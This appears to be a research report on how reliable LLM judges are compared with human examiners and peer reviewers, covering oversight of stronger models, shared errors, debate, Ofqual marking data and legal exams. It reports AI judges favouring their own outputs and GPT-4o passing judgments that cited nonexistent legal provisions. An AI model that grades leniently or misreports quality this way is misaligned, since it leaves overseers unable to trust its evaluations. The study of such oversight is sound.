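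*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 judges on 350 of these pairs, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 71.7% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 88.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both on a low reasoning setting, tied for the highest score at 93.1%.

This is a very large improvement in about two years. However, GPT-4o wrote the responses in these 350 pairs, so a judge such as GPT-6 Astra is grading a far weaker model. Comparing two responses also tends to be easier than checking one on its own.

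Much of the improvement seems to come from better problem solving. Li and colleagues focused mainly on JEV, a cheap judge that returns a verdict and a probability without writing out any reasoning. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra when a judge could see the verdict in the text, as when one response is rude or contradicts a document. It was 14 points behind on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. The difference is clearest in code, where both judges scored at least 99% on pairs with a visible bug, but JEV was 21 points behind on competition problems where the judge had to trace what the program would do.

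Even strong judges can do badly when there is little to work out. Li and colleagues also tested judges on 200 general responses, half of which people had labeled as containing made-up claims and half as free of them. Without any reference or source, GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels 56% of the time, though its average stated confidence was 96%. JEV and GPT-4.1 mini did slightly worse. Faulty labels may explain some of the disagreement. In another part of the same dataset, a human check of 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 Astra had supposedly misjudged found that 24 of the labels were unsupported. But JEV's confidence was no better than chance at identifying which of its verdicts on the 200 responses disagreed with the labels, so a supervisor could not have used it to decide which responses needed a human check.

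### Is checking easier than solving?

The main objection to relying on reference answers is that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. A judge might then reliably check work it couldn't have done itself, and reference answers would become unnecessary as models improve. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that many current methods rest on this premise, including the common practice of generating several answers and keeping the one a judge rates highest.

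For some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. It is hard to find the two prime factors of a large number, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Programs are a partial example. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a setup in which a judge can't see the official tests or a reference solution, but can run code. If the judge rejects a program, it has to say what is wrong and supply an input that should make the program fail. Anyone who knows the correct output for that input can confirm the fault. A pass can't be confirmed this way, because the judge may have missed an input that makes the program fail.

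Elasky and colleagues tested models on harder problems. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and graded 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. This gap supports the objection less than it seems to, because a judge with only two verdicts to choose from will often be right by luck. Under the formula in the previous section, a judge with a = 0.95 and b = 0.55 that can solve 60% to 74% of problems should grade 79% to 85% of solutions correctly. That accounts for most of the measured gap, even though these values assume that the judge gains almost nothing from reading solutions to problems it can't solve. So the figures don't establish that the models could check many solutions to problems they couldn't solve.

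A judge often can't check a fact step by step. If it doesn't know the year of a treaty, it can't work out whether a stated year is right. It can still recognize a fact that it would not have recalled unprompted. *The Future of Facts* (2026) studied this with invented facts, which let the researchers control how much the models had seen of each one. Models checked facts better than they produced them, but only within a certain range of exposure. This makes sense, since a model can't recognize a fact it has never seen, and if it knows a fact well it can also produce it. A fact that only specialists know is likely to be outside that range.

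### When the judge is weaker than the candidate

Whether the premise holds also depends on how strong the checker is relative to the solver. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) had a model solve each problem several times and a checker choose among the solutions without an answer key. A checker stronger than the solver could do this. When the solver checked its own work, its approval was very weak evidence that a solution was correct.

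*Verification Beats Voting* expresses the value of an approval as a likelihood ratio, which is the share of right answers the judge passes divided by the share of wrong answers it passes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the rule for using it:

odds that a passed answer is right = odds before judging × (share of right answers passed / share of wrong answers passed)

If half the candidate's answers are right and a judge passes right answers at twice the rate of wrong ones (a ratio of 2), 67% of the answers it passes are right. The ratio was below 2 when solvers checked their own answers. When Opus 5.5 judged answers to the solar cell questions without a reference, its ratio was about 6 overall, but only about 1.8 on answers from the database system.

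The stronger checker's success is less useful to a supervisor than it may seem. For part of the test, the researchers altered existing problems and kept only those the checker could solve. The methods ranked in the same order on the original problems, so this selection probably doesn't explain the result. But the researchers did not test whether the checker would have done better by answering the problems itself. If so, its value as a judge comes from its ability to solve them.

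When a judge is too weak, its approval can be evidence that an answer is wrong. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model answered questions and another challenged the answers until it was satisfied. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Only 15.2% of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right, compared with 22.3% of the rest. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to Haiku's lack of knowledge. Haiku could raise objections only on subjects it knew something about, where Sonnet also did better, and it accepted answers it could not evaluate.

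With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro questioning, the accepted answers were right 27.9 percentage points more often than the others. Both models are much stronger, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. A cleaner comparison on graduate-level science questions kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the candidate and replaced a small judge, Gemini Flash-Lite, with GPT-5.5-pro. The accuracy gap between accepted and other answers widened from 6.6 to 17.3 points.

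The main weakness in the claim that stronger models won't need reference answers is that the models being judged improve too, and a developer's newest model has no stronger model to check it. Better judges will be able to check today's models without references, as JudgeBench already suggests for GPT-4o.

### Errors that the judge and candidate share

The rule for updating the odds assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the candidate's. If both learned the same misconception, the judge will approve the wrong answers that result from it. Krumdick and colleagues saw something like this when models graded their own answers, and it may also happen when one model grades another.

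Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) judge 400 pairs of responses. Each model chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

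For example, if two models were each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, the second model would be wrong on 8% of the pairs the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong on about 60% of them.

Hossain and colleagues compared judges with other judges, but frontier models also write the answers being judged, and there is little reason to expect them to stop sharing mistakes in that role. Suppose 80% of a candidate model's answers are right, and a judge passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the candidate's, 97% of the passed answers will be right. If the judge shares the misconception behind 60% of the wrong answers and passes all of those, and 10% of the rest, the figure falls to 86%.

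The true overlap on open questions is probably below 60%. When judges choose between only two responses, any two that are wrong must have made the same choice, but two models can give different wrong answers to an open question. Wrong labels in the test also inflate the correlation, because accurate judges will all disagree with them. Li and colleagues found many questionable labels among the items that most of their judges were marked wrong on.

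Choosing a judge from another company doesn't seem to help much. The average correlation between frontier models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between frontier models and small open ones, it was 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. The majority vote of the three frontier judges was correct on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven models.

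Shared errors also limit the usefulness of old tests. JudgeBench measures how well a new judge catches mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024. A newer candidate no longer makes many of those mistakes, and a similar judge is more likely to share the ones that remain. A judge's false acceptance rate may therefore be much lower on an old candidate than on a new one.

### Critiques and debate

If a judge can't find an error alone, another model might point it out. The best-known version of this idea in AI safety is debate, in which two models argue before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. Some early experiments showed clear benefits, but mostly when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Those gains may have come from the judge learning what was in the text.

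Elasky and colleagues tested debate with a judge that could see everything except the reference answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. For comparison, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

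In three of the five combinations of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points. This score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The judges' false acceptance rates fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their false rejection rates hardly changed. The other two combinations showed no benefit.

The judges gained only when the critic could classify solutions better than they could alone and they checked what the critic said. In one combination that showed no benefit, the judge was gpt-oss-20b. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of its correct verdicts and found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it had mostly summarized the critic's opinion instead.

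The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit. Further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged, so a developer could get the same result much more cheaply by asking for a single critique. Five combinations are too few to establish the conditions firmly, but the result is encouraging because the judges were much weaker than the candidates. For example, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, but it judged solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5%.

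When the critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions and rarely invented objections. The critic and the proposer were the same model, so they may share misconceptions, which would explain this pattern. A critique can bring a weak judge close to the critic's level, but it won't reveal a mistake that the critic also makes.

People may benefit from debate more consistently than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer, which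 might be true or false, accuracy did not improve.

The results for LLM judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. Both models began with far more accurate beliefs than the human judges, so they had less room to improve and more accuracy to lose if a persuasive argument for the wrong side swayed them. Even after a debate, the human judges were only about 8 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining their votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, still well short of what a judge with a reference would likely achieve on a choice between two statements.

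## How human markers agree as the mark scheme fixes less

In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott of the University of Wisconsin sent copies of the same two English papers to high schools and asked teachers to grade them out of 100. The grades from more than a hundred teachers ran from 64 to 98 for one paper and from 50 to 97 for the other. To test whether the grades varied because English is subjective, they repeated the exercise in 1913 with a geometry paper. The grades varied even more, from below 30 to above 90.

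The teachers disagreed on the geometry marks because they had no common mark scheme. Some took marks off for untidy work or poor spelling, while others graded only the mathematics. Even when questions have right answers, as in geometry, markers won't agree unless they also agree on what earns marks. Exam boards now settle that in advance, and where the questions allow this, their markers agree far better than those teachers did.

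### How Ofqual measures marking

The most detailed modern figures come from Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England. Students there take GCSEs at about 16, and AS and A levels at about 17 and 18. Markers work on screen, often on one question at a time, so several people may mark different parts of a student's paper.

Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some of the students' real answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The exam boards mix these answers, called seed items, into every marker's workload, where they typically make up about 5% of the total. Markers can't tell which answers are seed items, so each board can check its markers against a hidden key for as long as marking lasts. A marker who strays outside a set tolerance of the definitive marks may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop.

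Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics: An update* (2018), used these records to estimate how often students get the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have given them. They had 16.4 million marks from 453 exam papers in the summer of 2017, nearly all for seed items.

For each question, they calculated the average difference between the markers' marks and the definitive mark, and the variance of that difference. They then added up the averages and the variances across all the questions in a qualification. Adding variances assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated, which is reasonable when different people mark them. The square root of the total variance is the standard deviation, or typical size, of the error in a student's final mark. If the errors follow a bell curve, the total average and standard deviation determine the chance that a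 student ends up in the definitive grade. Finally, they averaged that chance over all the students, weighted by how many got each mark.

Suppose a grade covers 10 marks and the standard deviation is 5. A student whose definitive mark is in the middle of the grade has a 68% chance of getting that grade, and one right on the boundary has a 48% chance. If better marking cuts the standard deviation to 1.5, the chance in the middle rises to nearly 100%, but on the boundary it is still only 50%. The chance of getting the right grade depends on the width of the grades as well as on the marking, so a board could improve it by having fewer, wider grades.

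The chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature. Sherwood (2019), in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That's the good news…*, read most of the values in between off Ofqual's chart, and the geography value comes from Wonkhe, a higher education website.

| Subject | Chance of the definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96% |
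| Biology | 85% |
| Economics | 74% |
| Religious studies | 66% |
| Geography | 65% |
| English language | 61% |
| History | 56% |
| English language and literature | 52% |

Each figure is the median for the subject's qualifications. Some subjects had few with complete data, and the lowest figure rests on only three.

Large errors were rare. In every qualification, the chance of getting either the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95, and in many it was close to 1. This is partly because students at the extremes are easy to grade. Someone far above the top boundary, for example, will get the top grade from almost any marker. But even when Rhead and colleagues left out the highest and lowest grades, the subject medians ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

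The gap between subjects dates back to at least 1994. In *The reliability of marking of General Certificate of Secondary Education scripts*, Newton found that markers of that year's exams were extremely consistent in mathematics and notably less so in English.

### Is a different mark a wrong mark?

Sherwood, an independent consultant, weighted the subjects by their number of entries and concluded that about one grade in four is wrong. Ofqual is more cautious in its own report, noting that some answers have more than one legitimate mark but the boards record only the definitive one. If every legitimate mark could be counted as correct, the share of correct grades would be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

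In *How reliable are exam grades?*, Curnock Cook calls Sherwood's claim a gross misrepresentation because expert examiners won't always agree on exactly how many marks an essay deserves, and in many subjects several marks on either side of the definitive one are equally defensible. Sherwood replies that students receive grades, not ranges. If 35, 36 and 37 are all legitimate marks for a paper and the pass mark is 36, whether the student passes depends on who marks it.

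Both arguments seem right. The 52% figure is not a measure of accuracy, as Curnock Cook argues, but it is still a fair measure of how much the result depends on the marker, as Sherwood argues. It doesn't measure accuracy because some of the other 48% of students got a grade that an expert could defend. The same caution applies when testing an LLM judge against human marks. A judge that matched the definitive grade 60% of the time would do about as well as trained examiners in English language, but far worse than them in mathematics.

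There don't seem to be any newer published figures of this kind. Ofqual still measures consistency every year, but its summary of this research, *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, mentions a concern that publishing the results might compromise the monitoring of live marking. When a member of parliament asked a question, Ofqual (2025) again referred to its published research and gave no new figures.

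Ofqual does publish data on marks that schools challenge. *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors* (Sherwood, 2025) reports that schools challenged 4.6% of grades after the summer 2025 exams, and that 24.1% of those challenges led to a new grade. Reviewers changed 38.8% of the individual paper marks they checked. These numbers can't replace the seed data because schools choose which marks to challenge, and the error rate among the others is probably lower. Reviewers are also supposed to change a mark only if they find a marking error, so a harsh but defensible mark should stand.

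### Several examiners, the same papers

Seed items are an imperfect measure of marking because senior examiners choose them and tend to avoid answers that are hard to mark. To avoid this problem, Holmes, Morin and colleagues, in *Marking consistency studies*, had teams of up to eight examiners mark the same 100 papers, mostly chosen at random, for each of 23 exams. They compared every examiner's total with that of the principal examiner, who led the marking. The table gives the standard deviation of the differences, as a percentage of the marks available, for exams that also had seed data.

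| Exam | Seed items | Same papers, several examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics GCSE | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Biology GCSE | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| English language GCSE | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Economics A level | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| English literature GCSE | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| English literature AS | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| History AS | 11.2% | 14.8% |

The two methods put the exams in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94, so the differences between subjects are unlikely to come from how the boards choose seeds. The spread was about a third larger in the new study. Some of that increase probably comes from the harder answers, which would mean the earlier table somewhat overstates the chances of a definitive grade. But the examiners were also working eight months after the real exams, on unfamiliar software, with no seeds to check their marking against and nothing at stake for the students.

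These percentages don't depend on grade boundaries, so the ranking changes slightly. Marks were a little more consistent in English language GCSE than in economics A level, yet English language students were less likely to get the definitive grade. This may be because each English language grade spans fewer marks, though the grade figures also cover a different mix of exams.

Team leaders, who supervise other examiners, were only slightly closer to the principal examiner, differing by 6.6% of the marks on average compared with 7.4% for ordinary examiners. This gap is tiny compared with the one between mathematics and history, so what people are marking seems to matter much more than their rank.

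### Is it the question or the mark scheme?

Mark schemes come in three main types. An objective scheme lists the acceptable answers, such as the name of an organ. A points-based scheme lists things worth one mark each, up to a maximum. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of work, such as "a clear argument with some supporting evidence", and the marker decides which description fits best. An objective scheme is close to a reference answer, and a levels-based scheme is a kind of rubric.

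Agreement falls in the same order. *The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes*, a Cambridge Assessment paper, notes that markers are typically less accurate with levels-based schemes than with the other two. One suggested reason is that long answers need more interpretation and are more likely to contain something the scheme doesn't cover.

*Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2008) compared agreement on individual questions from 38 exam papers, with about 100 students for each. A comparison like this can't show that levels-based schemes cause the disagreement because, as a shorter version from 2009 explains, the type of scheme goes together with the number of marks and the length of the answer. Exam boards use objective schemes for one-word answers worth one mark and levels-based schemes for essays worth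 20, because nobody can write an objective scheme for an essay.

The number of marks available for a question independently affects how often markers agree. A one-mark question allows only two possible marks, while a 20-mark question allows 21, so an exact match is harder. In the first version of their analysis, *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), Rhead and colleagues found that exact agreement fell steeply as the maximum mark rose. Physics papers consist mostly of short questions, and about 95% of the 2.2 million seed marks in physics in 2015 matched the definitive mark exactly. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports a figure of 50% for English.

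When Rhead and colleagues divided the errors by the maximum mark, most of this pattern disappeared. The standard deviation of the errors was a roughly constant share of the marks available, whether the question was worth 2 marks or 20. That would make an essay exam less reliable even if markers were proportionally no less accurate on each essay than on a short question.

To see why, suppose the standard deviation is 12% of the maximum mark on every question, and compare two papers worth 80 marks each. The first has 40 questions worth 2 marks each. Its standard deviation is 0.24 marks per question and 0.24 × √40, or about 1.5 marks, for the whole paper, which is 1.9% of the total. The second has four essays worth 20 marks each. Its standard deviation is 2.4 marks per essay and 2.4 × √4, or 4.8 marks, for the whole paper, which is 6% of the total. Marking is about three times as inconsistent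 on the essay paper because there are fewer separate judgments whose errors can cancel out.

This can't be the whole explanation. In the study by Holmes and colleagues, the standard deviation for the three AS history exams was 10% to 15%, five to eight times the figure for mathematics. Rhead and colleagues compared questions worth six marks in seven subjects and still found differences, with the lowest exact agreement in geography. So the answers must matter too, presumably because examiners weigh the strengths and weaknesses of an essay differently.

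There is less evidence on what a better scheme could achieve. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability*, a 2014 review, found little detailed research on the question and few clear conclusions. *Tools for the trade*, a paper on what makes GCSE marking reliable, cites a 1983 finding that more specific mark schemes increase reliability. But Pinot de Moira (2013), in *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability*, found that most of the variation came from peculiarities of individual answers, and recommended only small changes to the schemes.

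Comparing exams in the same subject gives a rough idea of how much a better mark scheme could improve agreement. For English language GCSE, the standard deviation was 6.3% at one exam board and 11.7% at another. In mathematics, it was between 1.8% and 2.0% at all three boards. The English papers also differed in their questions, students and examiners, so the mark schemes can't explain all of the gap between them. But even the lower English figure was more than three times the mathematics ones. Most of the difference between subjects therefore seems to come from the type of question, and less from how well the mark scheme is written. To test this properly, people would have to mark the same answers under different schemes, as in some experiments with rubrics.

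### Reviewers of research

Peer review lacks nearly everything that helps examiners agree. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it asks a few researchers whether the work is sound, new and important. They may get a form with broad criteria, but there is no definitive mark or set of seed items.

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of how well journal reviewers agree, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, which means that roughly a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between papers that reviewers agreed on, and the rest came from the particular reviewer. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, so the true figures may be lower.

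Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, compared the decisions of whole committees instead of single reviewers. In 2014, the organizers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. Of the 166 papers with two decisions, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

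The two committees disagreed on 26% of papers. They would often have agreed by chance because most submissions were rejected. Random decisions with the same acceptance rates would have produced disagreement on 39% of papers, which gives a kappa of 0.33. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference was about five times larger. Two committees reviewed 882 papers and disagreed on 23%. Again, a different committee would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Kappa was almost the same as in 2014, so the process was about as random as before.

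Part of the disagreement arises, as in exams, because many submissions are close to the standard for acceptance, where a small change in score reverses the decision. Reviewers may still be good at recognizing clearly weak work. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with the number of citations each had since received. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but there was no correlation among accepted ones. Citations are about the best substitute for an answer key available in this case, but still a poor one, since fashionable topics and famous authors also attract them.

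### Averaging several markers

If one reviewer is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask more. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how much this helps. If a single marker has reliability r, the average of k markers has reliability:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.34 and four reviewers, this gives 1.36 / 2.02, or about 0.67.

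| Number of reviewers | Reliability of their average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 0.90 |

The formula follows from splitting each score into a part that any reviewer would give the paper and the individual reviewer's error. If the total variance of the scores is 1, a reliability of 0.34 means that the common part has a variance of 0.34 and the error has a variance of 0.66. Averaging four reviewers leaves the common part unchanged but divides the error variance by four, to 0.165. The common part is then 0.34 of a total variance of 0.505, or 67%. Each extra reviewer helps less than the one before, because less error remains to remove.

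Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1949 study by Wiseman, who added up four examiners' marks for each essay in an exam for 11-year-olds. Wiseman did not expect the examiners to agree with each other, and claimed a combined reliability of up to 0.946. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.81 for a single examiner. This is very high for essays, and later researchers have questioned the claim.

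The formula assumes that the markers' errors are unrelated. If one reviewer is too harsh because of a bad mood, another may be too generous, and the two errors tend to cancel out. But if all the reviewers overrate papers on fashionable topics, the average score for those papers will also be too high. The formula can't detect this, because it treats anything the reviewers have in common as part of the paper's merit.

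Suppose 0.24 of the 0.34 that reviewers have in common reflects the quality of the paper, and the other 0.10 reflects a shared taste for fashionable topics. Quality then accounts for 24% of the variance in one reviewer's scores and 48% of the variance in the average of four. With a thousand reviewers, the reliability would be almost 1, but quality would still account for only about 71% of the variance. A journal that looked only at reliability would therefore overestimate how well its scores measure quality.

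This is also why voting added so little accuracy for the three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested.

Human markers can share a large difference from the principal examiner. In the study by Holmes and colleagues, five examiners marked 100 AS history papers set by the exam board OCR. Their marks were higher than the principal examiner's by an average of 11.2% of the available marks, and the standard deviation of the differences was 10.2%. Averaging the five examiners' marks would at best have reduced the standard deviation to about 4.6%, and would have left the average difference at 11.2%.

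Nobody would have noticed the problem without the principal examiner's marks, and even with them it isn't certain who was at fault. Holmes and colleagues suggest that the examiners may have misunderstood the standard, but couldn't rule out that the principal examiners' standards had drifted in the months since the real exam.

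## LLM judges on professional work with no single right answer

Two competent lawyers may prefer different versions of the same memo, and most professional work has no final authority to settle such disagreements. Researchers who test LLM judges on this kind of work therefore compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. If the two are close, the researchers often conclude that the judge could replace one of the experts.

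### Choosing between two deliverables

OpenAI's *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists, turned their real work into tasks for AI models. Each task came with the professional's own finished product, such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The 220 tasks in the public set each took a professional nearly seven hours on average.

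Other experts from the same occupation then ranked a model's version against the professional's, with neither labeled. They did not use the professional's version as a reference answer, so a model could beat it. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, so the researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. Each verdict was scored 1 if it favored the model, 0 if it favored the professional, and 0.5 if it was a tie, and agreement was 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the automated grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts themselves.

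The five-point gap is larger than it looks because picking winners at random would score 50%, which puts the experts 21 points above chance and the automated grader 16. The averages also mix easy and hard comparisons. Experts preferred GPT-4o's version only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the professional's version would have agreed with most of their verdicts on GPT-4o. Both agreement rates were highest for the weakest models and lower for the strong ones, whose work was harder to distinguish from a professional's.

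The automated grader fell furthest short of the experts when grading output from OpenAI's own stronger models. This fits other evidence that models favor their own responses. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders, and excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader could not handle them, for instance when grading required internet access.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, has since run newer models on the same tasks. An early version of its test asked Gemini 3 Pro to choose between two models' outputs, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. The current version, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, also uses blind pairwise comparisons and converts them into Elo ratings, which are scores based on which model wins each comparison. These ratings reflect the judge's preferences. The 65.7% figure is weak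 evidence of whether experts would agree with the judge, because it comes from a different grader and models from 2025.

### Legal essays marked against a model solution

Law exams give an LLM judge more reference material, since they usually come with a model solution and a marking scheme. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used cases from German legal education, where the candidate has to find the relevant rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and state the result. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, an expert's reference solution and a rubric with ten criteria worth 100 points in total.

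The researchers compared the judge with human reviewers on 45 solutions: 15 written by people alone, 15 by people with AI help, and 15 by models. Three reviewers marked each solution blind with the same rubric. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass/fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60. Its mark for a typical solution was 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average, but it had almost no overall tendency to mark too high or too low. The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for each solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

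GPT-5.4-mini missed the reviewers' average by 10.8 points, probably slightly less than another reviewer would have. If reviewers' marks for a solution follow a bell curve, an average gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest of three marks implies a standard deviation of about 14. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would then miss the average of the first three by about 13 points. Even a judge that always gave the average mark of a very large panel would miss by about 6.5, because three reviewers are a small sample.

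However, these reviewers were not a demanding standard. Nagl and colleagues describe the reviewers' disagreement as comparable to that in a 2024 study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on Germany's scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart on average in Hufeld's study and 5.2 in BenGER, but this gap grows with the number of graders. By the same bell-curve calculation, the standard deviation was about 1.7 points for Hufeld's 23 graders and 3.1 for BenGER's three. The BenGER reviewers apparently disagreed nearly twice as much, perhaps because their cases were harder, which made it easier for a judge to look as good as one of them.

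Nagl and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether the judge could replace a reviewer. For each of the five people in the reviewing pool, they checked whether the judge's marks agreed with the other reviewers' marks at least as well as that person's did, with a small allowance in the judge's favor. On solutions by people, GPT-5.4-mini passed for three of the five reviewers, although with so few reviewers the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. It passed for none of them on solutions by models, and the other five judges in the study also did worse on the models' solutions. There were only fifteen solutions by models, but they are the most relevant to overseeing AI.

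The judge and the reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution. The reference helps little with such results, because the judge has to recognize on its own that the other route is also sound.

Average scores were more reliable than individual scores. AI help raised people's scores by 15.7 points when the judge graded the work and by about 14 when the human reviewers did. The other five judges also each ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97.

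An LLM judge can be badly wrong even when it has a reference solution, as one was when marking the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write judgments on the 2025 exam case. The official committee marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

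| Criterion (maximum) | Committee: GPT-4.1 | Committee: Claude 4 Sonnet | Committee: Bielik 2.6 | GPT-4o: GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o: Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o: Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 | 10 | 1 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 8 | 4 | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
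| Language and style (10) | 7 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 | 30 | 8 | 88 | 90 | 85 |

The committee found errors in all three judgments that would have disqualified a human candidate. Among other things, the models cited provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist, and Bielik dated its judgment earlier than the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4o gave all three a comfortable pass. Its language scores for the two larger models were close to the committee's, and most of the difference in the totals came from the scores for law and facts. The judgments read so professionally that even the committee at first thought they were legally sound, and GPT-4o may well have been rewarding the same polish.

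The test was small, covering only three judgments and one older LLM judge, GPT-4o. Karp and colleagues report the committee's marks as single scores, so we can't compare GPT-4o's agreement with the committee to the members' agreement with each other. The committee also probably knew it was marking models, which may have made it stricter. But citing a nonexistent article is an error no matter who marks it, and gaps of 51 to 77 points are far larger than the usual disagreement between legal graders. GPT-5.4-mini did not show this leniency on the German cases, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

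### When the safest mark is in the middle

Three examiners scored the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8. This is a harder case, because it is not clear that any of them was wrong. The answer was one of 15 that the examiners and 26 LLM judges marked for *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Every examiner and LLM judge saw the question, the official marking regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

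Part of the question was whether a supplier could demand payment from a company for refrigerators. The candidate correctly concluded that the supplier could and discussed good faith, but never named Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that the reference answer relies on. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The regulation does not specify which score range applies when an answer omits the decisive provision. Examiner A considered the reasoning unusable, while B and C considered it good.

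The same problem arose with two other answers to this question.

| Rater | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

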